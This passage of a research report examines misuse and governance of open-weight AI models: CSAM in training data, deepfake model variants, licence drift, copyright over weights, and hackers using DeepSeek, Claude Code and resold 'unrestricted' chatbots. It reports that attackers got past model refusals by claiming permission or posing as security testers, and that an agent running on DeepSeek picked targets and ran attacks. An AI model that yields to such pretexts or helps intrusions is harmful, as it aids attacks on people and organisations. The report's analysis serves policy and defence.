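LAION then obtained about 16 million hashes from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds abuse images online and has them removed. LAION deleted 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 from the Stanford report. It also removed about 65 million other entries that had a very high pornography score and suspicious keywords. In August 2024 it released the result, Re-LAION-5B, to applicants who gave their affiliation and agreed to use it for research.

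LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. The bound applies only to images that child-protection organisations already knew about, since a list of hashes cannot identify new ones.

Cleaning the dataset did not change the models already trained on it. Thiel told Fortune (2023) that hosting sites could stop offering the older versions of Stable Diffusion. About a year later, people were still downloading version 1.5 from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, according to *Deepfakes on Demand*, an Oxford Internet Institute study (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025).

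### Abuse images and deepfake models

*Generative ML and CSAM*, a 2023 report by Stanford Internet Observatory and the child-safety organisation Thorn, found that people were already using open image models to make child abuse imagery. In a 2024 case study for Partnership on AI, Thorn reported that offenders widely used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and that other organisations had seen the same. Thorn considered this version a uniquely high risk, partly because its training data combined sexual images of adults with harmless images of children. In the updated analysis, 82.8% of the sampled AI-made abuse images looked like photographs, up from 66% in the original. The Internet Watch Foundation reported similar findings on realism.

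These percentages describe how convincing the images are, not how many exist. Counts cover only images that analysts have found and judged illegal, so they miss private collections and can rise simply because analysts search harder. An image seldom shows which model made it, so linking the images to open models requires other evidence, such as what offenders say about their tools.

Hawkins and colleagues counted the tools instead. They searched Civitai, a site for sharing image models, for variants that their makers had tagged "Celebrity", which almost always meant realistic images of an identifiable person. They found 34,439, with about 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and December 2024. Most were small add-on files that adapt an existing model to one person's appearance. Some makers said they had used as few as 20 photographs, and according to online guides, training took about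 15 minutes on a consumer computer.

Not all the subjects were celebrities, and one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. Women were the subjects of 97 of the 100 most downloaded variants. In a second search, across Civitai and Hugging Face, the team identified roughly 2,000 deepfake variants by hand, and 96% of them were of women.

Every item in this count is a modified open model, so the link to open models is firm, but the link to sexual abuse is less certain. Civitai did not allow sexual images of real people, so makers had reason to hide that purpose, and Hawkins and colleagues had to infer it from tags and descriptions. About 14.5% of the variants were tagged "sexy", and far fewer had an explicit tag. The researchers generated no images themselves. A download might lead to thousands of images or none, and the count leaves out privately shared models.

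Surveys reflect victims' experience more closely. Hawkins and colleagues cite surveys in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and 13% of British teenagers had experienced one. The figures show that the problem is common, but a pupil who has seen such an image rarely knows what software produced it.

### Why the marginal risk is unusually clear

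Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk, meaning harm beyond what existing tools allow, in sexual images made with open models. The 2023 report by Stanford and Thorn supports a similar conclusion for images of children. Kapoor and colleagues found that it covered the existing risk, the existing defences and the harm that open models added. Computer-generated abuse imagery had been rare before the new models, which could produce new images of children who had already been abused. Offenders caught with real photographs could claim that they were artificial, and moderators and police would have to sort through more material to find a child in danger.

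The harm is also more direct than in most kinds of misuse. A fraudster with a language model still has to deceive someone, and a would-be poisoner still needs materials and skill. A realistic sexual image of a real person can harm that person as soon as someone shares it, and making such an image of a child is itself a crime in many countries.

*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) notes that users can leave out an open model's filters, and that many older models whose developers never screened the training data for abuse images remain available. The evidence on Flux, which Black Forest Labs released in August 2024, suggests that a new open image model can still add to misuse. Uploads of celebrity variants to Civitai jumped that month, and makers added almost 2,400 in December. In their second search, Hawkins and colleagues found 1,271 deepfake variants of Flux, which had been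 available for about five months, and 810 of Stable Diffusion. The comparison is rough because they searched by model name and will have missed variants whose names mention neither family. But Flux's better quality and easier customisation probably attracted people whom Stable Diffusion had not.

### Why nobody has enforced the licence

No licensor is publicly known to have acted against someone who used Stable Diffusion to make abuse images or deepfakes. In their 2025 paper, McDuff and colleagues called tools for tracking compliance "severely lacking" and noted that the clauses against misuse had not been tested in court. They proposed public complaint systems and ways to trace a model's origin, rather than concluding that the licences were useless.

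Better tracing would solve only part of the problem. Someone who risks prison for making abuse images is unlikely to worry about a claim for breach of licence. The licensor has little to gain from suing an individual with no money, and the person in the image generally cannot sue under a licence she never signed.

### Closed tools, criminal law, hosts and payments

Closed image generators can be abused too. In early 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot hosted by Elon Musk's company xAI, publicly had it turn large numbers of photographs of women and children into sexualised images. Keeping a model's weights private evidently does little to prevent misuse if the company sets weak rules. But xAI could restrict the feature once regulators objected, whereas nobody can restrict the copies of Stable Diffusion on people's computers. Hawkins and colleagues say that closed models' filters often make sexual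 deepfakes harder to create.

Criminal law applies regardless of the licence, and police have investigative powers that a licensor lacks. When Hawkins and colleagues wrote, the law had large gaps for images of adults. Britain had banned sharing sexual deepfakes but was only planning to ban making them, and the United States had a patchwork of state laws. Congress has since made it a federal crime to publish such images. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, also includes an offence of making, possessing or distributing an image generator designed to produce child abuse imagery.

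Hosting sites can act sooner and without going to court, and their record shows that enforcement matters. Civitai banned realistic depictions of minors, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to produce them. The site said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse imagery and was removing about five to ten a month. Its rules on adults were looser. Sample images could not be sexual, but a model of a real person could stay up even if its description hinted at sexual use. Deepfake variants made up about 18% of the Civitai models in the second search and 4% of those on Hugging Face, whose policy required the consent of anyone depicted. The team selected models differently on the two sites, which may explain some of the gap.

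A host that runs a suspicious model to check it could create illegal images. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) describes a way to test whether someone has specialised an image model for child abuse material without generating any images. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) aims to do the same by examining the weights of LoRA add-on files. Such methods could help hosts screen uploads before publication instead of waiting for complaints.

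Payment companies have influence over the sites that host models. Civitai needed card payments to sell credits to its users, and in 2025, under pressure from payment companies, it banned all models of real people. Payment companies have less influence over the people who make the models, since celebrity variants on Civitai had earned only about $1,500 in tips by the end of 2024.

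## How licence terms are lost between a model and a product

Stable Diffusion's licence obliges anyone who passes the model on to include its list of forbidden uses. Without such a duty, a licence would reach only the people who get a model directly from its developer. But the duty is easy to neglect, and terms can disappear whenever someone copies, modifies or builds on a model. Researchers have measured this licence drift at several points between a training dataset and a finished application.

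### Where the terms fall away

The chain often starts with a dataset. A university might publish a set of annotated medical questions for non-commercial use, and a company might then train a commercial model on it. The law is unsettled on whether the dataset's terms bind the model, and outsiders often don't know enough to raise the question. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found that only 7.1% of 1.9 million models on Hugging Face listed their training datasets in the field provided for them.

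More terms disappear when people modify a model. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, compared 320,065 pairs on Hugging Face, each consisting of a model and a version derived from it. The licences differed in 15% of the pairs (about 48,000), and most changes loosened the terms. For instance, Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who distributes a modified version to include the original agreement, which bans certain uses. When a version derived from a Gemma model had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such bans. Derived models also had shorter descriptions, on average about half as long as those of the originals.

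Licence terms can be lost each time a model is modified. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 7% of downloads on Hugging Face to models that have been modified at least twice. It also shows downloads shifting from models that anyone may use for any purpose to models with acceptable-use policies, so more downloads now come with restrictions that can be lost.

A start-up that wants to use a modified model may pay an inference provider to run it instead of downloading it. The start-up then agrees to the provider's terms, which may not include the developer's restrictions. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) describes a website that offered Stable Diffusion with no terms on the page. People who use the start-up's application usually see only the application's terms, and may not know which model it runs on.

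### The 2025 audit of models and applications

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced licences from datasets to applications. They collected licence information for 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models on Hugging Face, then searched Python files on GitHub for the names of 9,112 of the more popular models. Because a name might appear only in a comment, they also analysed the structure of the code and looked for any of about 11,000 known ways of running a model. This left 136,375 software repositories that used 6,999 models.

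A licence scanner identified each project's terms. The team sorted the licences into categories, including permissive, non-commercial and "machine-learning" licences. The "machine-learning" category covers licences with use restrictions, such as Llama's and the OpenRAIL family. The team then wrote rules for which kinds of licence could follow which. A link counted as a conflict if, for example, the model's licence required later users to keep its restrictions but the application had a permissive licence.

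| Step | Links compared | Links in conflict | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 79,667 | 13,921 | 17.5% |
| Model to application | 362,424 | 128,568 | 35.5% |
| Dataset to application, compared directly | 204,307 | 50,977 | 25.0% |

The 35.5% is a share of all links between models and applications, including those from permissively licensed models that had few terms to lose. Only 0.4% of the applications built on use-restricted models had a licence of the same kind, compared with 6.7% for non-commercial models. Replacing a machine-learning licence with a permissive one accounted for 84.9% of all conflicts at this step.

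It is much less certain how many of these conflicts are breaches. When Jewitt and colleagues applied older rules, the conflict rate fell from 35.5% to 1.1% under those from an earlier study and 3.2% under those from the European Commission. They reasonably argue that the older rules were not designed for machine-learning licences, but the 35.5% figure depends heavily on how one reads those licences. They assume that an application must include the model's terms even if its own code has a different licence. But many Python projects contain no weights. The code names a model and downloads it from Hugging Face when someone runs the program, and a programmer who puts an MIT licence on that code may not be claiming anything about the model. In a preliminary check, the team found that 81.5% of projects using closed models through an API also had permissive licences, although their developers had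 no weights to relicense.

The audit is better evidence of what later users can see. Someone who copies a chatbot project and finds only an MIT licence has no reason to suspect that the model's own licence forbids using it to give medical advice.

A simple calculation illustrates how quickly such losses could add up. Suppose that each step has a 35.5% chance of dropping a restriction, and that one step has no effect on the next. The chance that the restriction survives two steps is:

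(1 − 0.355)² = 0.645² ≈ 0.42

If each step independently dropped a restriction 35.5% of the time, the restriction would survive two steps about 42% of the time and three steps 27% of the time. Real chains differ from this calculation in three ways. The 35.5% includes links where there was no restriction to drop, so it understates the loss for a restricted model. The steps also affect one another, because once someone relabels a model as Apache-licensed, the next developer sees no restriction to preserve. And the step from dataset to model often involves different restrictions from the step from model to application. Most of the terms lost between models and applications came from the model's own licence rather than from a dataset, which helps to explain why the conflict rate was lower when datasets were compared directly with applications than when models were.

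### Missing licence texts and notices

Permissive licences have light conditions too. The MIT and Apache licences require people who redistribute the work to include the licence text and copyright notices. In their 2026 audit, Jewitt and colleagues checked whether models came with these documents. They traced 124,278 chains from a dataset through a model to an application, then examined those in which the dataset, model and application were all labelled with a standard permissive licence.

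Of the 4,077 models in these chains, 95.8% lacked the full licence text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. By comparison, 74.2% of applications on GitHub had both. Large organisations did no better than hobbyists. Only seven of 462 datasets and models from 15 prominent publishers, including Google, Microsoft and Meta, had both. Even when a model came with everything required, only 5.75% of the applications that used it included its copyright notice.

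The team searched only files with likely names, and in a test sample this method missed every licence in 6.4% of repositories. It would also have missed reworded notices, but these errors are far too small to explain the result. The design of the two sites is a more likely cause. On Hugging Face, the licence is mainly a label in a model's description, while programmers on GitHub by convention include a separate licence file.

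Jewitt and colleagues warn that using a model without these documents may fall outside the licence and expose the user to a lawsuit. For a model labelled MIT, that risk seems small, since a developer who chose that label is unlikely to sue over a missing file. Leaving the documents out matters more for restrictive licences, because a ban on misuse has to be passed on in the same kind of document.

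Most of the models in RedMonk's scan had no licence. If copyright protects weights, nobody may copy these models without the owner's permission; otherwise, anyone who finds the files may copy them.

### Carelessness and evasion

Most of the losses look careless, though none of these audits measured intent. Developers leave out the text of permissive licences even though they gain nothing by it. Laufer and colleagues found that about 30% of derived models had descriptions containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", which suggests that their makers gave the documentation little thought. In the 2025 audit, the team's software could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications, so most of those developers could have kept to the terms by choosing a different licence.

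Deliberate relabelling is harder to identify. RedMonk notes that some models trained using Llama carry an Apache licence that their makers had no right to grant, but it is unclear from the label whether the makers knew this.

The Japanese company Rakuten faced accusations of "license laundering" over Rakuten AI 3.0. On its page for the model, Rakuten credits "the best from the open-source community" and lists the Apache licence. According to the technology site KOCPC, Rakuten had removed the MIT licence file of DeepSeek's V3 model and added a notice acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright only after public criticism. KOCPC considers this a calculated attempt to hide the model's origin. That is possible, but the evidence would also fit a team that replaced one permissive licence with another without much thought. The missing term concerned credit for DeepSeek, not misuse.

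Since wrongdoers can ignore a licence anyway, relabelling weakens a use restriction mainly by hiding it from people who would have obeyed it.

Companies seldom publish the code of the products they sell, so an audit of GitHub cannot show which models those products contain or whether the companies negotiated separate permission. They may comply with licence terms more often than hobbyists because they have lawyers and more to lose, or less often because outsiders cannot check.

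### Whether copyright protects weights

A developer that discovers a violation still needs a legal claim. Software licences usually rest on copyright, because copying a program without permission is an infringement and the licence grants that permission on certain terms. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this basis holds for model weights under American law.

Their first reason is that copyright requires a human author. The US Copyright Office has refused to register images produced from a written prompt, reasoning that the user does not control how the machine carries out the instructions. They argue that training a model is similar, because the developer chooses the data and the method but an automated process sets the billions of individual weights. US copyright also excludes processes and methods of operation, and weights may be purely functional in this sense.

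Copyright protects compiled software even though, like model weights, it is a long string of numbers that nobody can read. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights are different because a compiler translates code that a person wrote, whereas nobody writes weights in any form. They also doubt that a developer could claim copyright in the weights as a compilation of training data, since most developers do not own that data and collect it largely by automated means. Copyright probably covers the small program that a developer supplies for running its model, but users can easily switch to another.

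Other scholars consider it an open question whether choosing the data, algorithms and parameters is enough to make someone the author of the weights (Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi, 2024, *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression*).

Courts have so far ruled only on related questions. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* reported that a Munich court held that fixing a work in a model's parameters can count as reproducing it, within days of the High Court in London reaching the opposite view. These rulings concern the rights of people whose work went into the training data, and do not give the company that trained the model a copyright of its own.

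In a Chinese case, Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, had trained a model that turned users' photographs and videos into animated characters, and a rival app then launched a similar effect. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court found the two models' structure and data largely identical. National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports that the court's ruling of 31 March 2025 protected Douyin's model under unfair-competition law but not under copyright. That helps a company whose competitor has taken its work, but it would probably be little use against a fraudster, who does not compete with the developer and may have downloaded weights the developer itself had published.

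### Contracts, remedies and the lack of rulings

Without copyright, a developer can try to sue for breach of contract, but a contract normally binds only those who agreed to it. Anyone who downloads Llama or Stable Diffusion from the official page must click to accept the terms, and American courts generally enforce such agreements. Someone who finds a re-uploaded copy with the terms removed has not agreed to them. Licence drift therefore weakens a contract claim more than a copyright claim, because copyright applies whether or not a person has seen a licence.

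In the United States, federal copyright law can also override a contract that tries to recreate rights which copyright withholds. Appeals courts disagree about how far this doctrine, called pre-emption, goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one court held that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright and can be enforced. In 2022 another rejected a claim that Google had breached the terms of the lyrics site Genius by copying its transcriptions of lyrics that Genius did not own. Henderson and Lemley expect courts to be least willing to enforce bans on building competing models, but accept that some narrow bans on harmful use might survive.

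Even if copyright applies, a court may treat a ban on misuse as an ordinary promise. American law distinguishes conditions, which limit the permission to copy and can make a violation copyright infringement, from covenants, which are promises made alongside that permission and enforceable only as contract terms. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that terms in an open source licence were enforceable conditions, but those terms governed how people copied and distributed the software. A ban on harassment concerns what someone does with a copy they already have, so it looks more like a covenant.

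What a developer can win depends on whether it sues for copyright infringement or breach of contract. Copyright owners can ask a court to stop the infringement and award damages. In 2024, a French appeals court awarded the software company Entr'Ouvert substantial damages against the telecoms company Orange over an open source licence. Damages for breach of contract usually compensate for the claimant's own loss. A developer that gives its model away loses little money when a stranger uses it to harass someone, so it could expect to recover little.

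In late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce a model's responsible-use terms. Meta eventually gave up sending takedown notices over LLaMA as copies spread and recipients contested the notices. No reported judgment since late 2024 appears to have settled whether the use restrictions in a model licence are enforceable.

Public authorities can act against misuse without relying on a licence. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. Henderson and Lemley prefer this route and argue that legislatures, not companies, should decide which uses of AI to forbid. Broad private terms can deter honest research and restrict competition, so they see some benefit in courts refusing to enforce them.

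California's AI Transparency Act requires developers to bind licensees by contract to keep a system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. A developer that learns a licensee has disabled this feature must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

### Moonshot's terms for Kimi

Licence terms are more likely to work when they apply to a few large companies that the developer can identify. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, wrote its terms for such companies. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence with one added paragraph, which Willison (2026) quotes in full. The added paragraph requires any commercial product or service with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently in its interface. This requirement also covers products built on modified versions. Kimi K2.5, released in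 January 2026, has the same clause, but the name to display is "Kimi K2.5".

Moonshot set stricter terms when it published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. A company that runs a "Model as a Service" business now needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before making any commercial use of K3 if the company and its affiliates have together earned more than $20 million over any 12 months. This threshold is much lower than the branding threshold, which applies to revenue in a single month. The requirement targets large inference providers, which can compete with Moonshot by selling access to K3 without having paid to develop it.

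Most other businesses are exempt from this requirement. According to DeepLearning.AI's newsletter item *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, companies can use K3 internally without restriction, and the definition of Model as a Service excludes customer-facing chatbots and AI features embedded in other products. A bank could therefore run K3 for its staff or offer customers a K3 chatbot without negotiating with Moonshot, though a large enough commercial product would still have to display the model's name. In December 2025, the French company Mistral imposed a broader restriction on its coding model Devstral 2, granting no rights to companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

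Terms like these protect revenue and attribution far more than they limit misuse. Neither the MIT licence nor the paragraph added for K2 forbids fraud, hacking or weapons work. K3's new requirement depends on a company's business and income, so a small criminal group would fall below the threshold.

The commercial terms are also easier to enforce than bans on misuse. Henderson and Lemley note that American courts are less likely to override a contract that includes a promise to pay, and a negotiated agreement with Moonshot would probably include one. Large customers have their own reasons to negotiate. As the law firm Reed Smith explains in *Who's liable if your AI model generates infringing content*, many providers of closed models promise to cover customers who are sued over a model's output, while open-weight licences, including Kimi's, typically disclaim all liability.

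### How Cursor came to build on Kimi

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a programming tool, launched its Composer 2 model without mentioning Moonshot's Kimi model. Users spotted references to Kimi and pressed the company for an explanation, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*. Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson, its vice-president of developer education, said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2, and Cursor's own training for the rest.

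Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) openly names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and explains why the team chose it. The team tested candidate models on coding knowledge, ability to keep track of a program's state, and how well they predicted the company's own code. It also considered how efficiently each would run. The team then trained K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, on a collection consisting mostly of code. After that it used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted programming tasks in simulated Cursor sessions and training favoured the better solutions. Moonshot's branding clause covers derivative works and makes no exception for substantial retraining like this.

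Whether Cursor had to display the model's name depended on its revenue and on any separate agreement with Moonshot. The blog WhyOps estimated Cursor's revenue at around $167 million a month, more than eight times the licence's threshold, and reported that the name Kimi K2.5 appeared nowhere in Cursor's interface. It also reported that Moonshot's head of pretraining had publicly asked why Cursor was not respecting the licence.

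But Moonshot's official account soon congratulated Cursor and said it was proud that Kimi had provided the foundation. In the same statement, which Willison reproduced on 20 March, it said Cursor had access to K2.5 through the inference provider Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership".

The statement shows that Moonshot approved of the arrangement, but the terms of the partnership do not appear to be public. A separate agreement can waive the conditions of a public licence, so Cursor may never have had to display the name. Alternatively, Moonshot may have decided that having a prominent commercial user mattered more than displaying the name. The dispute ended without a court interpreting the clause. An audit of public repositories would also miss a product like Composer 2, and Moonshot explained the partnership only after users had identified the underlying model themselves.

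## Hackers and criminal services using open-weight models

Attackers also build on open-weight models, and some use them through an inference provider, as Cursor did with Kimi. If an attacker needed only a hosted service, the attack would still have gone ahead if the developer had kept the weights private and offered the same service. The attack depended on open release only if the attacker had to modify the model, or if every suitable service would have refused the work or cut the attacker off.

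### Intrusions directed through DeepSeek's service

In July 2026 Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking attacker in Zhuhai who had used a DeepSeek model to carry out part of the hacking. The attacker connected the model to Hermes Agent, an open source program that lets a model run commands on a computer, and sent it instructions through the messaging app Telegram. The model searched for vulnerable systems, downloaded attack code that other people had published, and chose which targets to try. From one session in May, Unit 42 recovered only one human instruction, which started the session.

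The attacker's configuration files show that the requests went to DeepSeek's own API. A second tool used Alibaba's cloud service, which offered Alibaba's Qwen and models from three other Chinese companies. All these companies publish weights, but Unit 42 reported no evidence that the attacker ran a downloaded copy. The attacker could have done the same with a closed DeepSeek model offered through an equally lax service.

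Every attack the model attempted on its own failed. It dropped one widely used program after finding only one vulnerable installation, which lacked a setting the attack needed. It then chose another program, with about 25,000 installations in China, and checked a small sample. Three ran vulnerable versions, but the published attack code did not work on them because they required a login. The attacker did the confirmed damage by hand, using conventional scripts to take data from three organisations and gain the ability to run commands on 11 other systems.

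Unit 42 says the attacker failed only narrowly, because less carefully configured systems would have been compromised. That is fair, but the model also twice pursued an attack before establishing that the target met the attack's conditions. Unit 42 also estimates that the model took minutes to do target analysis that would have taken hundreds of hours by hand. This probably overstates the gain, because the attacker already had scripts that did much of the scanning.

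The attacker was experienced and maintained a public tool that collected reports of new software flaws. DeepSeek mainly made the work faster and let it run unattended. The DeepSeek agent also exposed the attacker when it accidentally published a folder containing target lists, access keys and its own session logs.

A closed model may have contributed more to the damage. The attacker had given OpenAI's programming tool Codex access to folders of attack code. Unit 42 matched these folders to successful attacks but recovered no Codex conversations. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that before Unit 42 contacted it, it had already disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 thinks such controls probably pushed the attacker towards DeepSeek.

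Attackers in another campaign used open-weight and closed models together. *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the security company Hunt.io found an exposed folder of 2,431 files in June 2026, left by suspected Chinese operators who had breached government systems. According to Gurucul's *Suspected Chinese Operators Target Government and Financial Systems in Four Countries* (2026), the operators used Anthropic's Claude Code to carry out operations and keep their access, and DeepSeek to help develop attack code. Williams and colleagues had warned that comparing a model with existing ones can miss the risk from this kind of combined use.

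### The reported doubling of Chinese state-linked attacks

In August 2026 Bloomberg reported that, according to the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5, Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and to develop malicious software. The syndicated version on NDTV, *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, does not give the number of attacks, the dates compared or a definition of an attack.

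Without those details, the doubling is hard to interpret. A security firm can count only the attacks it learns about, so its figures may rise because it detects more of them or follows more groups. Governments also order more spying for reasons unrelated to software. Even if AI caused the whole increase, the figure counts attempts and does not measure how many succeeded or how much damage they did.

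TeamT5 has better evidence that the groups use these models, because it obtained scripts and logs from their operations. One group had DeepSeek write attack code. Another used a Chinese model, probably DeepSeek, against a Taiwanese company's email system. A third used DeepSeek to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains, which ordinary scanning tools can also do.

Bloomberg's report does not establish whether the groups downloaded DeepSeek or used its service. TeamT5's researchers said hackers liked that it was cheap to run and easy to customise, which would fit with their using a downloaded copy. The researchers also mentioned its weak barriers against hacking requests, which matter more on a hosted service because someone with the weights can remove them. They had recorded no incident involving Moonshot's more powerful Kimi K3 and believed it was too expensive for hackers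 to run.

The same report also describes misuse of closed models. One group posed as an engineer running security tests to get Claude Code to help it move through a Taiwanese technology company's systems. A Chinese company of about ten people, which sold hacking tools to at least four groups, consulted ChatGPT while building software to read messages stolen from a Western think tank.

### What the models add to existing skill

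In *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, Biasini (2026) reports on logs that Talos, Cisco's security research group, gathered from attackers' own computers. How much attackers gained from the models depended largely on their existing skill. Novices could produce malicious programs that technically worked but struggled to improve or update them, while experienced attackers pushed the models into building sophisticated tools.

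The labour market among criminals fits this finding. Since January 2026, the security company Sophos has seen more offers to hire or work with people who can use AI for crime. If the models supplied most of the necessary skill, criminals would have less reason to pay for it.

Refusals did little to stop the people in the Talos logs, who could usually get past them by saying they had permission. One attacker who did meet resistance switched to an uncensored model, which completed the task. Uncensored models are usually open-weight models that someone has modified, so open release matters in cases like this. But judging by the other logs, a more persuasive request to the first model might also have worked.

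The Talos collection comes from tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, which rely mainly on hosted models, so it cannot show how common local use is. Flashpoint, which sells intelligence on criminal groups, says some attackers now run models on private infrastructure, where defenders cannot see them. Outsiders have almost no way to check how many do. Investigators learned of most of the incidents described here because an attacker left files exposed or a provider investigated its own customers. A careful attacker using a downloaded model would avoid both kinds of discovery, so the small number of confirmed cases is weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

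Traces left in an attack seldom show which model was used either. In May 2026 Google's threat researchers described a criminal group's plan to exploit a previously unknown flaw on a large scale. The style of the code, including an invented severity score, convinced them that the group had used an AI model. They did not think it was Google's Gemini, but Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) does not identify the model.

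### What investigators found inside criminal chatbots

Criminals who don't want to set up a model themselves can subscribe to a chatbot marketed as unrestricted. The first well-known example, WormGPT, went on sale on a hacking forum in June 2023 for roughly €60 to €100 a month. According to Simonovich (2025), in *Cato CTRL Threat Research*, it ran on GPT-J, a small open-weight model that the research group EleutherAI had published two years earlier. WormGPT's makers shut it down that August, on the day a journalist identified one of them. Other sellers kept using the name, and Rapid7, a security company, says their versions share no code with the original and are often thin layers over commercial models.

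Simonovich examined two of these successors. Google investigated another service, Xanthorox, and the Russian security company Positive Technologies and researchers from ITMO University studied the leaked code of a fourth.

| Service | Model inside | How the seller ran the model |
|---|---|---|
| WormGPT (2023) | GPT-J, open-weight | Not reported |
| WormGPT successor (October 2024) | Mixtral, open-weight | Not reported |
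| WormGPT successor (February 2025) | Grok, closed | xAI's API |
| Xanthorox | Several, including Google's closed Gemini | Largely through commercial services |
| Service with leaked code (studied in 2026) | A Mistral model, open-weight | Not reported |

Simonovich identified the models inside the two successors by getting the chatbots to reveal their hidden instructions. A chatbot's description of itself can be wrong, but one seller had instructed its chatbot not to answer as "the standard Mixtral model", and the technical details the chatbot gave also matched Mixtral. Google had firmer evidence about Xanthorox because it could inspect its own accounts. The seller had advertised Xanthorox as a custom AI on private machines. Google Threat Intelligence Group's February 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* says criminals struggle to develop custom models and depend on mature ones.

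The leaked code shows that customers could get little for their money. Коммерсантъ's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on ordinary models sold as hacking AI, says more than 4,000 people had registered for the service and about 200 had paid. The service's instructions told the Mistral model to pretend to be unrestricted, and its answers repeated publicly available security articles. Two of the advertised hacking functions did not exist.

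A service like that adds little to what its customers could find with a search engine. Open weights made it cheap to set up, but Xanthorox and the Grok-based chatbot show that a seller can build much the same product on a closed model. The Mixtral-based version might be different, because Simonovich thinks its maker probably also fine-tuned the model on criminal material. Fine-tuning it unnoticed would be much easier with access to the weights.

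### Inference providers as a point of control

When a company offers an open-weight model as a service, its customers don't need their own hardware to run it. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, has 744 billion parameters, according to Forkast. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 372 gigabytes, more than ten times the memory of a good gaming graphics card. Most people who want to use such a model will therefore pay a provider to run it.

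Inference providers' ability to monitor and ban customers matters more as models get larger, because fewer wrongdoers can run the models themselves. But a well-funded group could still run a large model without an inference provider. One user commented on Hugging Face that GLM-5.2 runs on four "sparks", apparently meaning NVIDIA's small desktop AI computers, which together have 512 gigabytes of memory. Such a group could afford those, or could rent general-purpose cloud machines instead.

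Responsibility is also divided. The developer usually sees none of the requests. The provider sees them, but when they come through an application, it may see only the application maker as its customer. The application maker knows its users but may lack the staff or the will to investigate them. In the Zhuhai case, Alibaba's service offered models from several developers, and only Alibaba could connect all the requests to one customer. Neither Mistral nor xAI replied when a reporter asked about the WormGPT successors, according to The Record. xAI could close the account behind the Grok version, but Mistral may have had no connection with whoever was running Mixtral.

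Providers' terms commonly forbid hacking, but providers do not necessarily look for violations, and their practices vary widely. OpenAI refused requests and disabled an account in the Zhuhai case, and Google closed the accounts and projects connected with Xanthorox. DeepSeek's service, by contrast, kept working through a whole session of attempted intrusions. Unit 42 reports no refusal or ban by DeepSeek or Alibaba, though they might have acted later without saying so. The Talos logs show that American services also helped many attackers, so companies do not divide simply into strict and lax. None of these incidents shows how an independent provider such as Fireworks AI, which mostly runs models that others developed, deals with a customer who turns out to be a hacker.

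Bans have limited effect when attackers can get new accounts. The Zhuhai attacker reached the American tools through an intermediary, which hid where the requests came from. Google describes a trade in stolen access keys, and by May 2026 it was also seeing automated systems that registered new accounts and exploited free trials. Attackers use these methods to reach closed models even though they could download open ones for free, so they evidently still find hosted models worth having. Getting access this way takes time and money, and gives providers more chances to catch them.

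A customer banned by an American provider of an open-weight model can get the same model from a more permissive company in another country. The developer of a closed model can largely prevent this by choosing which companies may offer it. Foreign police may be unable to obtain the permissive provider's records, and its own government has little reason to press it over attacks abroad, especially when the attackers work for that government. A government may still favour enforcement when the targets are in its own country. The Zhuhai attacker used DeepSeek to target systems in China, so Chinese authorities had their own reasons to want the activity stopped.

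### Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 in July 2026

Safeguards on hosted models can also hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found when an AI system broke into the company's computers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intruder that gained access to internal datasets and stole credentials over a weekend, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events. The security team first tried to reconstruct what had happened using leading commercial models, but analysing the log meant submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

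The team turned to GLM-5.2 and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines, so no attack data or stolen credentials had to leave the company. The model helped establish the order of events, find which credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says its AI-driven analysis took hours instead of days.

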